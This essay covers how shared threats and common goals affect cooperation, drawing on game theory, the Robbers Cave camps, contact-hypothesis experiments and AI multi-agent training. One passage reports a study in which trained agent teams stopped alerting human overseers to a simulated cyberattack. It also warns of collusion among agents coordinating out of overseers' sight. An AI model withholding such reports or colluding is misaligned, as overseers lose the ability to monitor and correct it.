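# Shared External Challenges as a Route to Cooperation Among AI Agents and Humans

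## What is a shared external challenge, and why might it make rivals cooperate?

A shared external challenge is a problem or threat from outside a set of parties that harms or tempts all of them, and so gives them a reason to act together. Examples include a flood that endangers two feuding villages, or an army marching on both. The idea that such challenges turn rivals into partners is old, and versions of it appear in several disciplines. Evolutionary biologists use it to explain why animals hunt large prey or defend a territory together. Social psychologists tested it on quarrelling groups of boys around 1950. Economists have modelled it using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

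The same question now arises for AI agents, which are programs that take many actions on their own to complete a task. Developers deploy these agents in teams, and agents serving different people or firms also encounter one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, separates agents with identical objectives from those whose objectives overlap only partly or conflict completely. Agents with identical objectives can still fail to coordinate, as when two drivers follow different rules about which side of the road to use, but neither has a motive to shirk. Most rivalries are mixed-motive situations, in which the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. The survey also distinguishes shared goals from symmetric ones. Agents share a goal only if they win or lose together, so two agents who each want a prize that only one can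 win have symmetric goals and are competitors.

### Goals, enemies, natural threats and rewards

In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif defined a superordinate goal as one that groups in conflict find compelling but that none of them can reach with its own resources. At the boys' camp where he ran his experiments, everyone was hungry and the only vehicle that could fetch food had stopped working, so each group wanted it running and needed the other's help. A pleasant joint activity, such as watching a film in the same hall, creates no such dependence.

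A common enemy is a shared challenge that consists of another group or agent. Sherif found in a 1949 experiment that a common enemy brought groups together, but he left it out of his 1954 study, reasoning that uniting some groups against others leads to larger and more destructive conflicts in the long run. A natural threat, such as a drought or an epidemic, has no aims and does not pick its victims in response to what they do. Writers often blur this distinction. De Jaegher's (2021) review, *Common-Enemy Effects*, for example, counts nature, an individual or a group as possible "enemies". But an attacker who can watch a defence and adapt to it poses a different problem from a storm, and the models described below produce different results for the two.

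A shared reward is a training or payment scheme that scores every member of a team on the team's result, such as a sales bonus for a whole department. The designer decides who belongs to the team, what counts as success and when the arrangement ends, whereas the victims of a flood can't choose any of these. A shared reward also need not create a superordinate goal. If one capable member can earn the bonus alone, the others can collect it without contributing.

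### One game in three versions

Two players each decide whether to contribute to a joint project. A player who contributes gives up 3 points, and each contribution gives both players 2 points. If both contribute, each receives 4, gives up 3 and ends with 1. If neither contributes, each ends with 0. If only one contributes, that player ends with −1 and the other with 2.

A contributor gives up 3 and gets back 2, a net loss of 1, whatever the other player does. Not contributing is therefore the dominant choice, the one that leaves a player better off in every case. Two players who follow their own interest end with 0 each, when they could have had 1 each by both contributing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is defined by the order of its payoffs. A player does best by not contributing while the other does, next best when both contribute, worse when neither does, and worst by contributing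 alone.

Now a threat appears. Both players will lose 5 unless both contribute.

| Choices | No challenge | Loss of 5 unless both contribute | Loss of 5 unless at least one contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one contributes | −1 for the contributor, 2 for the other | −6 for the contributor, −3 for the other | −1 for the contributor, 2 for the other |
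| Neither contributes | 0 each | −5 each | −5 each |
| Name of the game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

Each player now does best by making the same choice they expect the other to make. If the other contributes, a player gets 1 by contributing and −3 by holding back. If the other holds back, a player gets −6 by contributing and −5 by holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, which are pairs of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. In one, both players contribute, and in the other, both hold back.

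A player who contributes still gives up a net 3 − 2 = 1, and averts the loss of 5 only if the other player contributes too. If the other player contributes with probability *p*, the expected saving is 5*p*, so contributing is best when *p* is at least 1/5 = 0.2. When the threatened loss is smaller, a player must be more confident that the other will contribute. A loss of 2 requires a probability of at least 0.5, and a loss of 1.25 requires at least 0.8.

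A threatened loss of less than 1 does not encourage cooperation. If the loss is 0.5 and the other player contributes, holding back brings 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and contributing brings 1. Both players therefore hold back, as they did before the threat, and each ends up 0.5 worse off. Even the loss of 5 makes joint effort possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who distrust each other will still hold back and get −5 each, which is far worse than their result before the threat.

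Suppose instead that a single contribution averts the loss. If one player contributes, the other again gets 1 by contributing and 2 by holding back, and so prefers to hold back. If one player holds back, the other gets −1 by contributing and −5 by holding back, and so prefers to contribute. This is the game of chicken, and it brings back free-riding, which means enjoying a joint result while others do the work. In each of the two stable outcomes, one player contributes and the other holds back, and each player prefers the outcome in which the other contributes. If neither can count on the other to contribute, they may end up in a third equilibrium, in which each chooses at random and contributes with probability 0.8. Both then hold back 4% of the time and suffer the loss, and each player's average payoff is 0.6, less than the 1 each would get if both contributed.

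Both problems get worse with more players. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (De Jaegher, 2020) models groups that succeed only if at least a set number of members contribute. Its formulas give the same 0.2 and 0.8 for two players when the benefit is five times the cost of contributing. If all seven members of a group must contribute, each must expect every other to do so with a probability of about 0.76, up from 0.2 with two players. If only one of the seven needs to contribute, each does so with a probability of about 0.24, down from 0.8, and the chance that nobody does rises from 4% to about 15%.

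His main result concerns the cases in between, where, counterintuitively, people can be more willing to share a harder task. A self-interested player's decision depends on the chance of being pivotal, meaning that the group needs that player's contribution to reach the required number. If four of seven must contribute, that chance never exceeds about 0.31 in a large population whose members meet at random in groups. With a loss of 3 and a net sacrifice of 1, contributing then reduces a player's expected loss by at most 0.94, which is less than the sacrifice, so cooperation cannot get started. If all seven must contribute, a player surrounded by contributors is certain to be pivotal, so cooperation can hold.

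All of this assumes that the players know what the task requires. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups of ten people had to put enough tokens into a common pool to avert a heavy loss for everyone. 80% of groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold was 150 tokens, but none did when it could be anywhere between 135 and 165. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the theoretical reason: uncertainty about the threshold turns the coordination problem back into a prisoner's dilemma, because no single contribution is likely to determine whether the group reaches it.

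### How the defenders' efforts combine

The economists Kris De Jaegher and Britta Hoyer have built the most developed account of these effects. It uses two quantities, which are how much a player gains from contributing when the other player contributes and how much when the other does not. In the example without a threat, both gains are 2. With a threat, the gains become 7 and 2 if both players must contribute to avert the loss, or 2 and 7 if one contribution is enough. Comparing the two gains with the cost of contributing, which is 3, is enough to identify the game.

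*By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016) models how a harsher environment can both encourage and discourage cooperation. In one model, the environment determines how far the players' efforts depend on each other; in another, it consists of a number of random attacks. Under harsh conditions, a player who deserts a joint effort suffers more from the desertion, which the paper calls the boomerang effect. But a player who starts contributing while the other does nothing also achieves less, and this "sucker effect" works against cooperation.

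Which effect prevails depends on the cost of contributing. If the cost is high, nobody cooperates in mild conditions anyway, so the sucker effect has no cooperation to destroy, and the boomerang effect can make joint effort stable. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, as in the example above. If the cost is low, adversity can undermine cooperation. If the cost in the example falls from 3 to 1 and the threat is removed, both players contribute whatever the other does. Suppose conditions then worsen, so that a lone contribution yields only 0.5 to each player while two together still yield 4 to each. A player who doubts that the other will contribute now prefers to hold back, since acting alone brings −0.5 and doing nothing brings 0. Two players who were certain to cooperate in mild conditions may therefore fail to do so under adversity, which De Jaegher (2019), in *Adversity and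 cooperation in heterogeneous pairs*, calls the deterrence effect.

He also finds that both predictions reverse when one partner gains much more from contributing than the other. In mild conditions, the stronger partner then contributes alone. If contributing requires a large sacrifice, growing adversity makes that lone effort pointless, and the stronger partner stops. If the sacrifice is small, adversity makes the weaker partner's help worth giving, and that partner joins in.

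Whether a threat is a natural hazard or a deliberate attacker matters because it affects how defensive efforts combine. If two towns guard stretches of the same wall against random accidents, the value of the defence is the sum of their efforts. An attacker who can see the wall will strike its weakest stretch, so the value of the defence depends on the smaller effort. De Jaegher and Hoyer showed in an earlier discussion paper, *Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (2012), that the first case gives a prisoner's dilemma and free-riding, while the second gives a stag hunt in which joint defence can last. It follows that a well-meaning government might prefer not to tell its citizens that a danger is natural, and that an enemy would do well to attack at random, as nature does.

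Their later work narrows the claim. In De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), *Collective action and the common enemy effect*, an intelligent attacker makes a difference only if the defenders commit first and visibly, and the attacker cannot commit to striking at random. Even then, its presence makes joint defence more likely for some values of the costs and benefits and less likely for others. De Jaegher (2017), *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*, also lets the attacker choose how often to attack. The unifying effect then survives only where the defenders' efforts depend least on each other.

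These models are better at predicting which outcomes are stable than which one the players will reach. To calculate the probability of cooperation in a stag hunt, De Jaegher (2020) assumes that every starting level of cooperation is equally likely. The two-player example then ends in joint effort 80% of the time, because any starting level above 0.2 leads there. That assumption is unlikely to hold for rivals with a history of betrayal.

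### Loyalty and trust

So far, the challenge has worked by changing the personal gains and losses of players who care about nothing else. It might also change whom each party counts as its own. Social psychologists call it recategorization when members of two groups stop thinking in terms of "us" and "them" and come to see a larger "we". A shared fate or a superordinate goal can encourage this shift. In the original game, a player who contributes gives up 1 and gives the other player 2, so anyone who values the other's gains at least half as much as their own will contribute even without a threat. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) derives similar thresholds for learning agents, using a more complex formula for how an agent weighs the payoffs of others.

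A common enemy usually changes both what people gain from cooperating and how loyal they feel to each other, so it is hard to tell which makes them cooperate. One approach is to remove the enemy but keep the incentive. Majolo and Romero (2018), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, comment on a study that did this. People whose group only had to reach a threshold cooperated as much as people whose group had to beat a rival. This suggests that incentives are the main cause, at least in short laboratory games between strangers, though working towards a threshold could itself create some fellow feeling.

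AI agents show something that resembles loyalty. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that agents built on large language models typically defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated more when given a higher score for their similarity to the other player. This could reflect attachment to their own kind, but it could also be self-interest. An agent that expects a near-copy of itself to make the same decision has reason to compare only the outcomes in which both do the same thing, and each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect.

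Working together can also build habits and trust. Sherif expected a series of joint tasks to reduce hostility cumulatively, and he reported that it did. In the stag hunt, trust raises each player's estimate of the probability that the other will contribute, and contributing is the better choice once that estimate is above 0.2. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain that the other will contribute still earns 2 by holding back and only 1 by contributing. Habit is stronger than trust in one respect, because people who contribute out of habit don't recalculate their payoffs each time.

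If a shared threat makes rivals cooperate only by changing their payoffs, they should stop cooperating as soon as the threat ends and the payoffs change back. Cooperation could outlast the threat if the rivals have come to see themselves as one group, have made a habit of cooperating, or expect to meet again.

### Reward and policy in AI agents

Most research on cooperation between artificial agents uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The agent has a policy, a rule that uses what it has observed to determine its action or the probability of each possible action. After an action or a whole task, the training program computes a reward, a number that measures how good the result was, and adjusts the policy to make actions that preceded high rewards more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in the same environment. If they receive a shared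 reward, the program has to work out how much each agent's actions contributed to the joint result, a problem called credit assignment.

For an agent trained this way, acting for gain is less distinct from acting out of habit than it is for people. The reward shapes the agent's policy during training, and the agent keeps acting on that policy afterward, whether or not anyone still computes a reward. A shared reward therefore first changes which actions are rewarded and eventually produces something close to a disposition, which may or may not carry over to situations outside the training.

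In a recent example, *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to fill every post in a small organisation, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight as specialists. All copies used the same policy, and training credited each equally with the team's result, without estimating individual contributions. Specialists planned or offered help to a teammate in 10% of team runs early in training and in almost 60% near the end.

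### Good for the team, bad for others

Agents that help their teammates do not necessarily help people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues also placed their agents in three scenarios where something had gone wrong that a human responsible for overseeing them ought to know about. Reporting to humans fell in two of the three and stayed low. In a simulated cyberattack, the share of runs in which any agent alerted the evaluation team dropped from 77% early in training to zero by the end, although the agents kept refusing to take part in the attack. The researchers suspect that reporting fell because agents were not rewarded for reporting to outsiders, but their experiments do not isolate the cause.

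The two-player game shows how genuine cooperation can do harm. Suppose the players are competing shops and "contributing" means keeping prices high. Each shop that does so loses 3 in sales because customers go to its rival or stay away, while the higher price level is worth 2 to each shop. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shops undercut each other and customers benefit. A shared challenge, such as a jump in rents that both can survive only at high prices, could move the shops into the stag hunt and keep prices high. Economists and lawyers call this collusion, which is cooperation at the expense of the people the parties are supposed to serve.

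*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda for building AI systems that cooperate well, warns that greater skill at cooperating can hurt those outside the cooperating group. Societies forbid some forms of cooperation, such as price-fixing and sharing answers in exams. The agenda also observes that competition between groups has been a major driver of cooperative ability, so training agents against a common enemy may be an effective way to teach them teamwork. But it would be hard to do this without also teaching them to coerce.

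Its case for going ahead is that large and widely spread gains in cooperative skill should do more good than harm. Those who cooperate benefit directly, while harm to outsiders is a side effect, and improvements in the power to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them. This argument depends on the gains being widely spread. They are not if two shops learn to cooperate faster than their customers can organise, or if a team of agents cooperates through a message board that its overseers are not on.

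## Does working towards a common goal end rivalry between groups of people?

The best-known evidence that a common goal can end rivalry comes from a 1954 summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1961) describe almost hour by hour how they turned strangers into enemies and then tried to reconcile them. They chose 22 boys of about eleven or twelve who did well at school, had never met one another, and came from stable, Protestant, middle-class families in one city. Sherif wanted to rule out old quarrels and troubled individuals as explanations for whatever followed.

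In the first stage the boys lived as two separate groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles, and each developed its own leaders, rules and favourite places. The staff then brought them together for a tournament whose prizes only one side could win. The boys began raiding each other's cabins, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag. In the third stage, which lasted about a week, the staff tried to make peace between the groups. By then two homesick Eagles had gone home, leaving 11 Rattlers and 9 Eagles.

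### Contact, thirst and a stalled truck

The staff first tested whether contact alone, through pleasant activities in the same place, would be enough. They brought the groups together seven times over a day and a half, for between 15 minutes and about an hour each time. The boys ate in the same hall, watched short films about the sea and let off firecrackers by the same road on the Fourth of July, but they kept apart and traded insults. When one Rattler noticed that his pencil carried the brand name "Eagle", he dropped it, and most of the others dropped theirs. The seventh meeting was a lunch, which turned into a fight with bread rolls and mashed potato.

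That afternoon the camp ran out of water. The staff had shut the valve on a tank more than a mile away, covered the valve with two boulders and stuffed sacking into the tank's tap. They asked for about 25 people to search the pipeline. Rattlers and Eagles searched alternate stretches in separate parties, so both groups had to take part to cover the whole line. When the thirsty parties met at the tank, boys from both sides took turns digging out the sacking with pocket knives. After 45 minutes the staff finished the job with wrenches. The Rattlers, some of whom still had water in their canteens, let the Eagles drink first.

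The goodwill ended at supper, when the groups had another food fight, as they had promised each other at lunch. They threw leftovers, bottle caps and paper, good-naturedly at first and then less so. In their conclusions, Sherif and colleagues acknowledge that the boys went back to their old divisions after meeting the first challenges, and that friction began to fade only over a series of them.

The next challenge was paying for a film. The staff told the boys that hiring *Treasure Island* would cost $15, more than the camp could pay. After some haggling, the boys voted for each group to give $3.50, or 39 cents per Eagle and 31 cents per Rattler. They accepted this as fair because both groups gave the same amount, even though each Eagle paid more than each Rattler. When the film began, the two groups still sat mostly on separate sides.

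Two days later the staff took everyone to a lake 60 miles away. The driver who was to fetch lunch pretended that his truck would not start, and the boys pulled it with the rope from the tournament's tug-of-war, which lay nearby. On the first pull the Eagles took one end of the doubled rope and the Rattlers mostly took the other. On the second they mixed, and when the engine started they shouted that they had won the tug-of-war against the truck. The leading Eagles then decided that their group should cook separately. But the meat had come as a single eight-pound piece, and the boys started preparing it together while they were still arguing about who should cook.

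By the last evening the two groups were putting on sketches for each other around a campfire, though no task required it. They asked to go home on the same bus. At a stop on the way, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize they had won from the Eagles on malted milks for all 20 boys, though they knew it would have bought everything they wanted for themselves.

### Friends, enemies and the numbers

The staff asked each boy whom he liked and disliked, once at the end of the rivalry and again on the last day.

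| | After the rivalry | After the joint tasks | If groups made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles | 6.4% | 36.4% | 47% |
| Eagles' friendship choices that went to Rattlers | 7.5% | 23.2% | 58% |
| Rattlers' rejections that went to Eagles | 75% | 15% | 47% |
| Eagles' rejections that went to Rattlers | 95% | 47.1% | 58% |

The last column is a simple benchmark. A Rattler could name 10 other Rattlers or 9 Eagles, so a Rattler who ignored the groups would give Eagles 9 choices in 19, or 47%. An Eagle could name 8 other Eagles or 11 Rattlers, which gives 58%. (The original table has a slip in it: the count printed for the Eagles, 15 choices out of 56, is 26.8% and not 23.2%.)

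Measured against that benchmark, the joint tasks ended the hostility between the groups but did not merge them. By the end, neither group disliked members of the other disproportionately, and the Rattlers disliked Eagles far less often than chance would suggest. But most friendships were still within the groups, and the Eagles chose Rattlers as friends less than half as often as boys indifferent to group would have done.

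The boys also rated each other on traits such as sneakiness. The share of unfavourable ratings the Rattlers gave the Eagles fell from 53% to 4.5%, and the share the Eagles gave the Rattlers fell from 76.9% to 22.6%. Mason had become the Eagles' leader during the tournament, where he fought hardest to win. As the groups made peace, he made friends with individual Rattlers but wanted the Eagles to do things on their own, and the Eagles followed him less and less.

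Sherif could have united the groups more quickly by giving them a common enemy, as he had in 1949, but he rejected that method for 1954. The 1949 camp was in Connecticut, and its groups were the Red Devils and the Bulldogs, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Journey to Robbers Cave*. Sherif and colleagues say they used a common enemy there for expediency. In 1954, a common enemy would have widened the conflict and spoiled the test, because nobody could have told whether the boys had come to need each other or only to dislike someone else.

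### One pair of groups and no control

The changes were large, but they happened in one pair of groups, and Sherif had no comparison pair that went through the tournament but not the joint tasks. The boys' anger might have faded anyway once the contests ended. Sherif argued that contact alone had failed with the same boys, but the contact phase and the joint-task phase differed in much more than their goals.

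The contact meetings lasted a few hours and came immediately after a bitter tournament, while the joint tasks were spread over about five days, which included a night by a lake and an excursion to Arkansas. The staff deliberately left the boys to themselves during the contact meetings, but during the joint tasks adults went along with the search parties, finished unblocking the tap and helped to cook the steaks. The first contact meeting also involved competition, since it was part of an experiment with a $5 prize for the winning group. The cook ended the food fights by telling the boys that she could not make such good meals if she had to spend her time cleaning up after them.

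The observers also knew what they were supposed to find. On the day of the mashed potatoes, the staff member living with the Eagles wrote that "mere contact between the groups without the introduction of superordinate goals" would not be enough. The same observers interviewed the boys about their friends at the end, and their expectations could have biased those interviews, though they are unlikely to explain why the Rattlers bought the Eagles a drink. It is safe to conclude that the hostility went away during a week of joint tasks. But one camp is not enough evidence to tell how much of the change was due to the tasks and how much to time, adult help and a good holiday.

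### The camp where no feud began

A year before Robbers Cave, Sherif ran a camp at Middle Grove in New York State, with groups called the Panthers and the Pythons. The boys competed but would not become enemies. *Necessarily collectivistic* (Platow and Hunter, 2014) reports that sportsmanship and mutual help prevailed, so the experimenters faked a raid on one group's cabin to make the boys blame the other group. According to Neatorama's *A Real-life Lord of the Flies* (2018), an article about a book by the Australian writer and psychologist Gina Perry, the boys then helped put a tent back up and began to suspect the counsellors. One suggested that perhaps the staff "just wanted to see what our reactions would be". In his later summary of the research, Sherif drew his conclusions from the 1949 and 1954 camps and left out Middle Grove.

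Perry worked in Sherif's archive and tracked down former campers. *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014) describes a reunion of two Rattlers after 59 years apart. Her book, *The Lost Boys*, presents Robbers Cave as a second attempt in which the staff handled the boys differently until they got the result Sherif expected. This criticism mainly weakens the claim that competition for prizes is enough to make groups hate each other. It weakens the claim about common goals less, because the boys did overcome their hostility, even if adults had encouraged it. But if the boys fought partly because adults steered them into it, they may have reconciled for the same reason.

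Platow and Hunter accept that the fake raid breached protocol but still defend the research. They point out that the 1953 boys had spent their first days together and made friends before the staff divided them, whereas the Rattlers and Eagles had never met. On this reading, the failed 1953 camp is a useful comparison. The boys there already thought of themselves as one group and treated the contests as a game, while the Rattlers and Eagles had no such shared identity and became hostile to each other.

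A British replication by Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer suggests the same. They studied scouts at camp who already knew one another, and Platow and Hunter report that competition between the boys stayed friendly. In *A Critical Test of the Sherifs' Robber's Cave Experiments*, Tyerman and Spencer report that loyalty within the competing groups fell during the camp, although Sherif's theory predicted a rise. Their results did largely support another of the Sherifs' hypotheses, about how individuals respond to appeals for cooperation between groups.

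The 1949 camp weakens this defence. Those boys had also mixed and made friends before the staff separated them, yet they became hostile enough to need a common enemy to reconcile them. Earlier friendship may make a feud less likely, but it can't guarantee that one won't start, and the camps also differed in their staff, boys and setting.

### Teammates and opponents in Indian cricket

To isolate the effect of a common goal, an experimenter has to give it to some people at random and not to others. The economist Matt Lowe did this with cricket leagues for Indian men from different castes, the hereditary groups that shape much of social life in India. He published the results in 2021 and discussed them alongside similar experiments in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe 2025).

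The men were randomly assigned to teams, some made up only of their own caste and others mixed. Opponents were also assigned at random, so some players faced many men from other castes and some faced few. Everyone played the same sport in the same leagues, but teammates shared the goal of winning, while opponents could win only by beating each other.

Playing on the same team as men from other castes had strong positive effects. When the men picked a team for a future match, those whose teammates had all come from other castes chose about 50% more other-caste players. Men who had played in mixed teams also traded and made friends with other-caste participants who had not been on their team, though this effect was weaker. Playing against other castes seemed to make relations worse, but Lowe's estimates of this effect are too imprecise to be sure.

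He also varied the pay. Some teams earned money according to each man's own performance, which gave teammates a reason to compete, and others according to the whole team's performance. Mixed teams improved relations about equally under both schemes. When the men had a match to win together, a shared reward added little, and some rivalry within the team did little harm.

The cricket experiment is much stronger evidence than Robbers Cave, but it cannot separate the effect of needing one's teammates from the effect of having a common opponent, because a cricket team's goal is to beat another team. Clochard (2026) points out in *Reducing Prejudice* that playing against someone is also less pleasant than playing with them and offers fewer chances of friendship, so it is almost impossible to change only the goal.

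Lowe describes an experiment at a factory in West Bengal, where the workers had no opposing team to beat. The economist Arkadev Ghosh randomly assigned Hindu workers to all-Hindu or mixed Hindu-Muslim production teams. Some teams did assembly-line work that required constant coordination, while others did jobs in which each worker could largely ignore the rest. Mixing lowered output on the assembly lines but not in the other jobs. Yet the Hindu workers' attitudes tended to improve only on the assembly lines. These results fit Sherif's central idea rather well. Working in the same room did little to improve attitudes, and having to rely on each other did more, even though it caused friction.

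### What many experiments show on average

Most later research has tested a broader idea, the contact hypothesis, which the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954. It holds that meeting members of another group reduces prejudice under favourable conditions, which researchers usually list as equal status, common goals, cooperation and the support of authorities. Working towards a superordinate goal, as Sherif defined it, meets two of these conditions, common goals and cooperation.

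For a long time, the published evidence for contact looked stronger than it was. Researchers are more likely to write up a striking result than a finding of no effect, and if they measure ten outcomes, they can emphasize the one that worked. Lowe therefore collected only pre-registered experiments, in which researchers publicly record their plans beforehand, and counted only the outcomes they had named in advance as primary. He found 41 experiments with 39,623 participants.

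Contact improved attitudes and behaviour by an average of 0.08 standard deviations in the experiments that isolated it from other activities such as training. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers usually vary. If half of people would otherwise answer a yes-or-no question favourably, an effect of 0.08 raises that share to about 54%. An earlier review of 27 experiments, most of them not pre-registered, had estimated the effect at 0.39, which would raise the share to almost 70%.

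Favourable conditions did not make the average effect larger. The in-person experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions had slightly smaller effects than the rest, and those that also lasted at least four hours had an average effect of about 0.05. Two experiments in the Norwegian army, where recruits shared rooms, tasks and a chain of command through eight weeks of boot camp, are good examples. Living with soldiers from ethnic minorities improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic, but not their view of whether immigrants make Norway a better place to live. Men who shared rooms with women held more egalitarian views afterwards, but the difference had disappeared six months later.

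Lowe argues that the conditions are not enough to make the effect large, not that common goals are useless. Experiments that randomly vary whether one of the conditions is present, as his own did, tend to find that it helps. Many of the experiments also involved little contact compared with Sherif's. The median was one hour, and half of them introduced each participant to only one member of the other group.

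People who meet members of another group often change their minds about those individuals but not about the group. In experiments that measured both, the effect on attitudes to the group was smaller by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations. For example, Salma Mousa ran football leagues in Iraq and randomly placed some Christians in teams with Muslims. These players were 49 percentage points more likely to be training with Muslims six months after the leagues ended, but they were no more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, attend a mixed social event or donate to a mixed charity.

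This problem could not arise at Robbers Cave, because every Rattler had lived beside all the Eagles for weeks. The study is therefore good evidence about rivalry between small groups whose members know each other by name, but much weaker evidence about rivalry between castes, religions or nations, where almost everyone on the other side is a stranger.

### When common goals go with smaller effects

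In August 2026, Clochard reviewed a broader set of 61 experiments in which people met in person, whether or not the researchers had registered their plans. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 65% on a yes-or-no question. For registered experiments alone it was 0.15, equivalent to a rise from 50% to about 58%. This is still nearly twice Lowe's figure, partly because Clochard used every main outcome that the papers reported, while Lowe used only those that researchers had committed to in advance. Both agree that contact helps on average and that estimates from unregistered experiments are too high.

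Clochard also found that experiments with stronger common goals had smaller effects, which nobody had reported before. To measure the goals, he gave online participants extracts describing how people had met in each experiment and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how far the design satisfied the common-goal condition. Other participants then guessed the average rating and could win money for accuracy, and he used their guesses as his measure. Experiments that scored ten points higher had effects about 0.07 or 0.08 standard deviations smaller on average. When he used his own ratings or ChatGPT's instead, the results were noisier and less consistent.

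The experiments differed in many ways at once, so this result doesn't show that common goals do harm, and Clochard warns against reading it that way. Conversations, for example, tended to have larger effects than shared classrooms or army service. Raters probably think that soldiers in a unit share more goals than two people having a conversation. If so, the effects of any other differences between army service and conversations will look like effects of the goals.

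The ratings also covered a limited range, from 43 to 86, so the comparison is mostly between moderately and strongly shared goals, whereas Lowe's cricket leagues compared shared goals with opposed ones. Clochard suggests that a common goal might help a good deal over the full range even if, within the upper part, stronger common goals go with smaller effects. He also considered whether researchers write up experiments with weak common goals only when the effects are large. If that were the cause, adjusting for the precision of each experiment should have weakened the pattern, but it left the pattern unchanged.

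Together, the features that best predicted an experiment's success accounted for less than 30% of the variation in results. Where the evidence from the cricket leagues conflicts with the correlation, the leagues deserve more weight, because chance decided who shared a goal, rather than the researchers' choice of setting. But the correlation does rule out a simple rule that programmes work better the more they stress common goals.

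### Success, separate jobs and a larger "we"

Every joint effort at Robbers Cave succeeded, which real life does not guarantee. The truck was in working order, and when the boys could not clear the tap, the staff did it for them. In 1977, the psychologist Stephen Worchel and his colleagues tested how much this mattered. They had groups compete, cooperate or work apart, then gave them joint tasks at which they either succeeded or failed. Working together generally made the groups like each other more, but groups that had competed earlier and then failed together liked each other less. In a 1980 follow-up by Worchel and Norvell, failure did not reduce liking when the groups could blame poor working conditions.

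A common goal is supposed to help rivals who distrust each other, but in a stag hunt these groups are the most likely to hold back and therefore to fail. Each side can then take the failure as proof that the other did not do its share, and will expect even less of it next time. Where failure is a real possibility, it is safer to begin with small tasks that the groups will probably manage. Attitudes on Ghosh's assembly lines improved even though output fell, but this is only a partial counterexample because nobody has to explain a slightly slower line as a failure.

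How the groups divide the work matters too. In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Wade, groups pursuing a shared goal were less friendly towards each other when it was unclear which group was responsible for what. Groups with distinct jobs can take pride in their own work and value what the other adds, but groups doing the same job are easily compared, and each may feel that it is losing its separate identity in the joint project. Sherif's boys often kept their groups distinct in this way. They searched alternate stretches of pipe, paid equal shares for the film and, once they were on better terms, took turns going in to meals first.

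In Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio's common in-group identity model, cooperation reduces bias mainly through recategorization, in which members of separate groups come to see themselves as one larger group. In an experiment they published with colleagues in 1989, two groups of three people met and then either stayed separate, merged into one group of six, or split into individuals. Merging reduced bias by making people like members of the other group more, while splitting reduced it by making them like members of their own group less. In a further experiment in 1990, cooperation reduced bias largely to the extent that it made people see themselves as one group. The model would also explain the camp of 1953, where people saw themselves as one group before the rivalry began.

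The main objection is that people may not want to give up their smaller group. Hornsey and Hogg tested this in 2000 with science and humanities students at an Australian university. Students encouraged to think of themselves only as members of the university showed more bias than those who thought of themselves as members of both the university and their own field. Gaertner and Dovidio have since allowed for such a dual identity, in which the smaller groups remain distinct within the larger one. The friendship choices at Robbers Cave fit a dual identity better than a merger of the two groups.

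The dominant group may also feel threatened by contact. Lowe describes two recent experiments in which cooperative contact had some negative effects, in both cases among members of the dominant group. Lebanese teenagers who had spent 12 weeks in classes with Syrians were less prejudiced afterwards, but also less likely to go to an event about Syrian culture. At a youth camp in West Bengal that Lowe and Ghosh helped to run, Hindu boys whose teams were half Muslim were later less willing to play with a Muslim stranger than Hindu boys whose teams were one-fifth Muslim. One explanation is that the boys had already had as much contact as they wanted.

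Two equal blocs may find it harder to form a shared identity than many small groups do. Bazzi and colleagues studied Indonesian villages where a government programme had resettled people from different ethnic groups. They found that families were more likely to speak the national language at home in villages with many small groups than in villages with a few large ones.

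## When does an outside threat unite people, and when does it divide them?

Early research on the social after-effects of war, one of the harshest outside threats a community can face, looked surprisingly hopeful. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) combined 16 papers that used surveys and behavioural experiments. Across more than 40 countries, people who had lived through wartime violence tended to take a larger part in community life and treat others more generously. The researchers cautioned, however, that some of the evidence suggested this extra cooperation was "parochial", or limited to a person's own group, and so might not bring wider peace.

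*Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025) draws on far more evidence, with 172 studies from over 50 countries. Barceló collected the original data and reran the analyses on a common scale, which measures how many standard deviations an outcome changes when exposure to violence rises by one standard deviation. Suppose half the people in a region lived through violence, and half of all its people belong to a community group. An effect of 0.07 would then mean that about 53.5% of those who lived through violence belong to a group, compared with 46.5% of the others.

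Researchers can't assign war at random, but just over a quarter of the studies come closer to an experiment, for instance by comparing places before and after violence reached some of them. The last column gives the results of these stronger designs. "Uncertain" marks estimates that fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Outcome | What it measures | All studies | Stronger designs |
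|---|---|---|---|
| Social group participation | Membership of community organisations, sports clubs and the like | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Altruism | Giving to others with nothing expected in return | 0.05, uncertain | Below 0, uncertain |
| Generalised trust | Belief that most people can be trusted | Near 0 | Near 0 |
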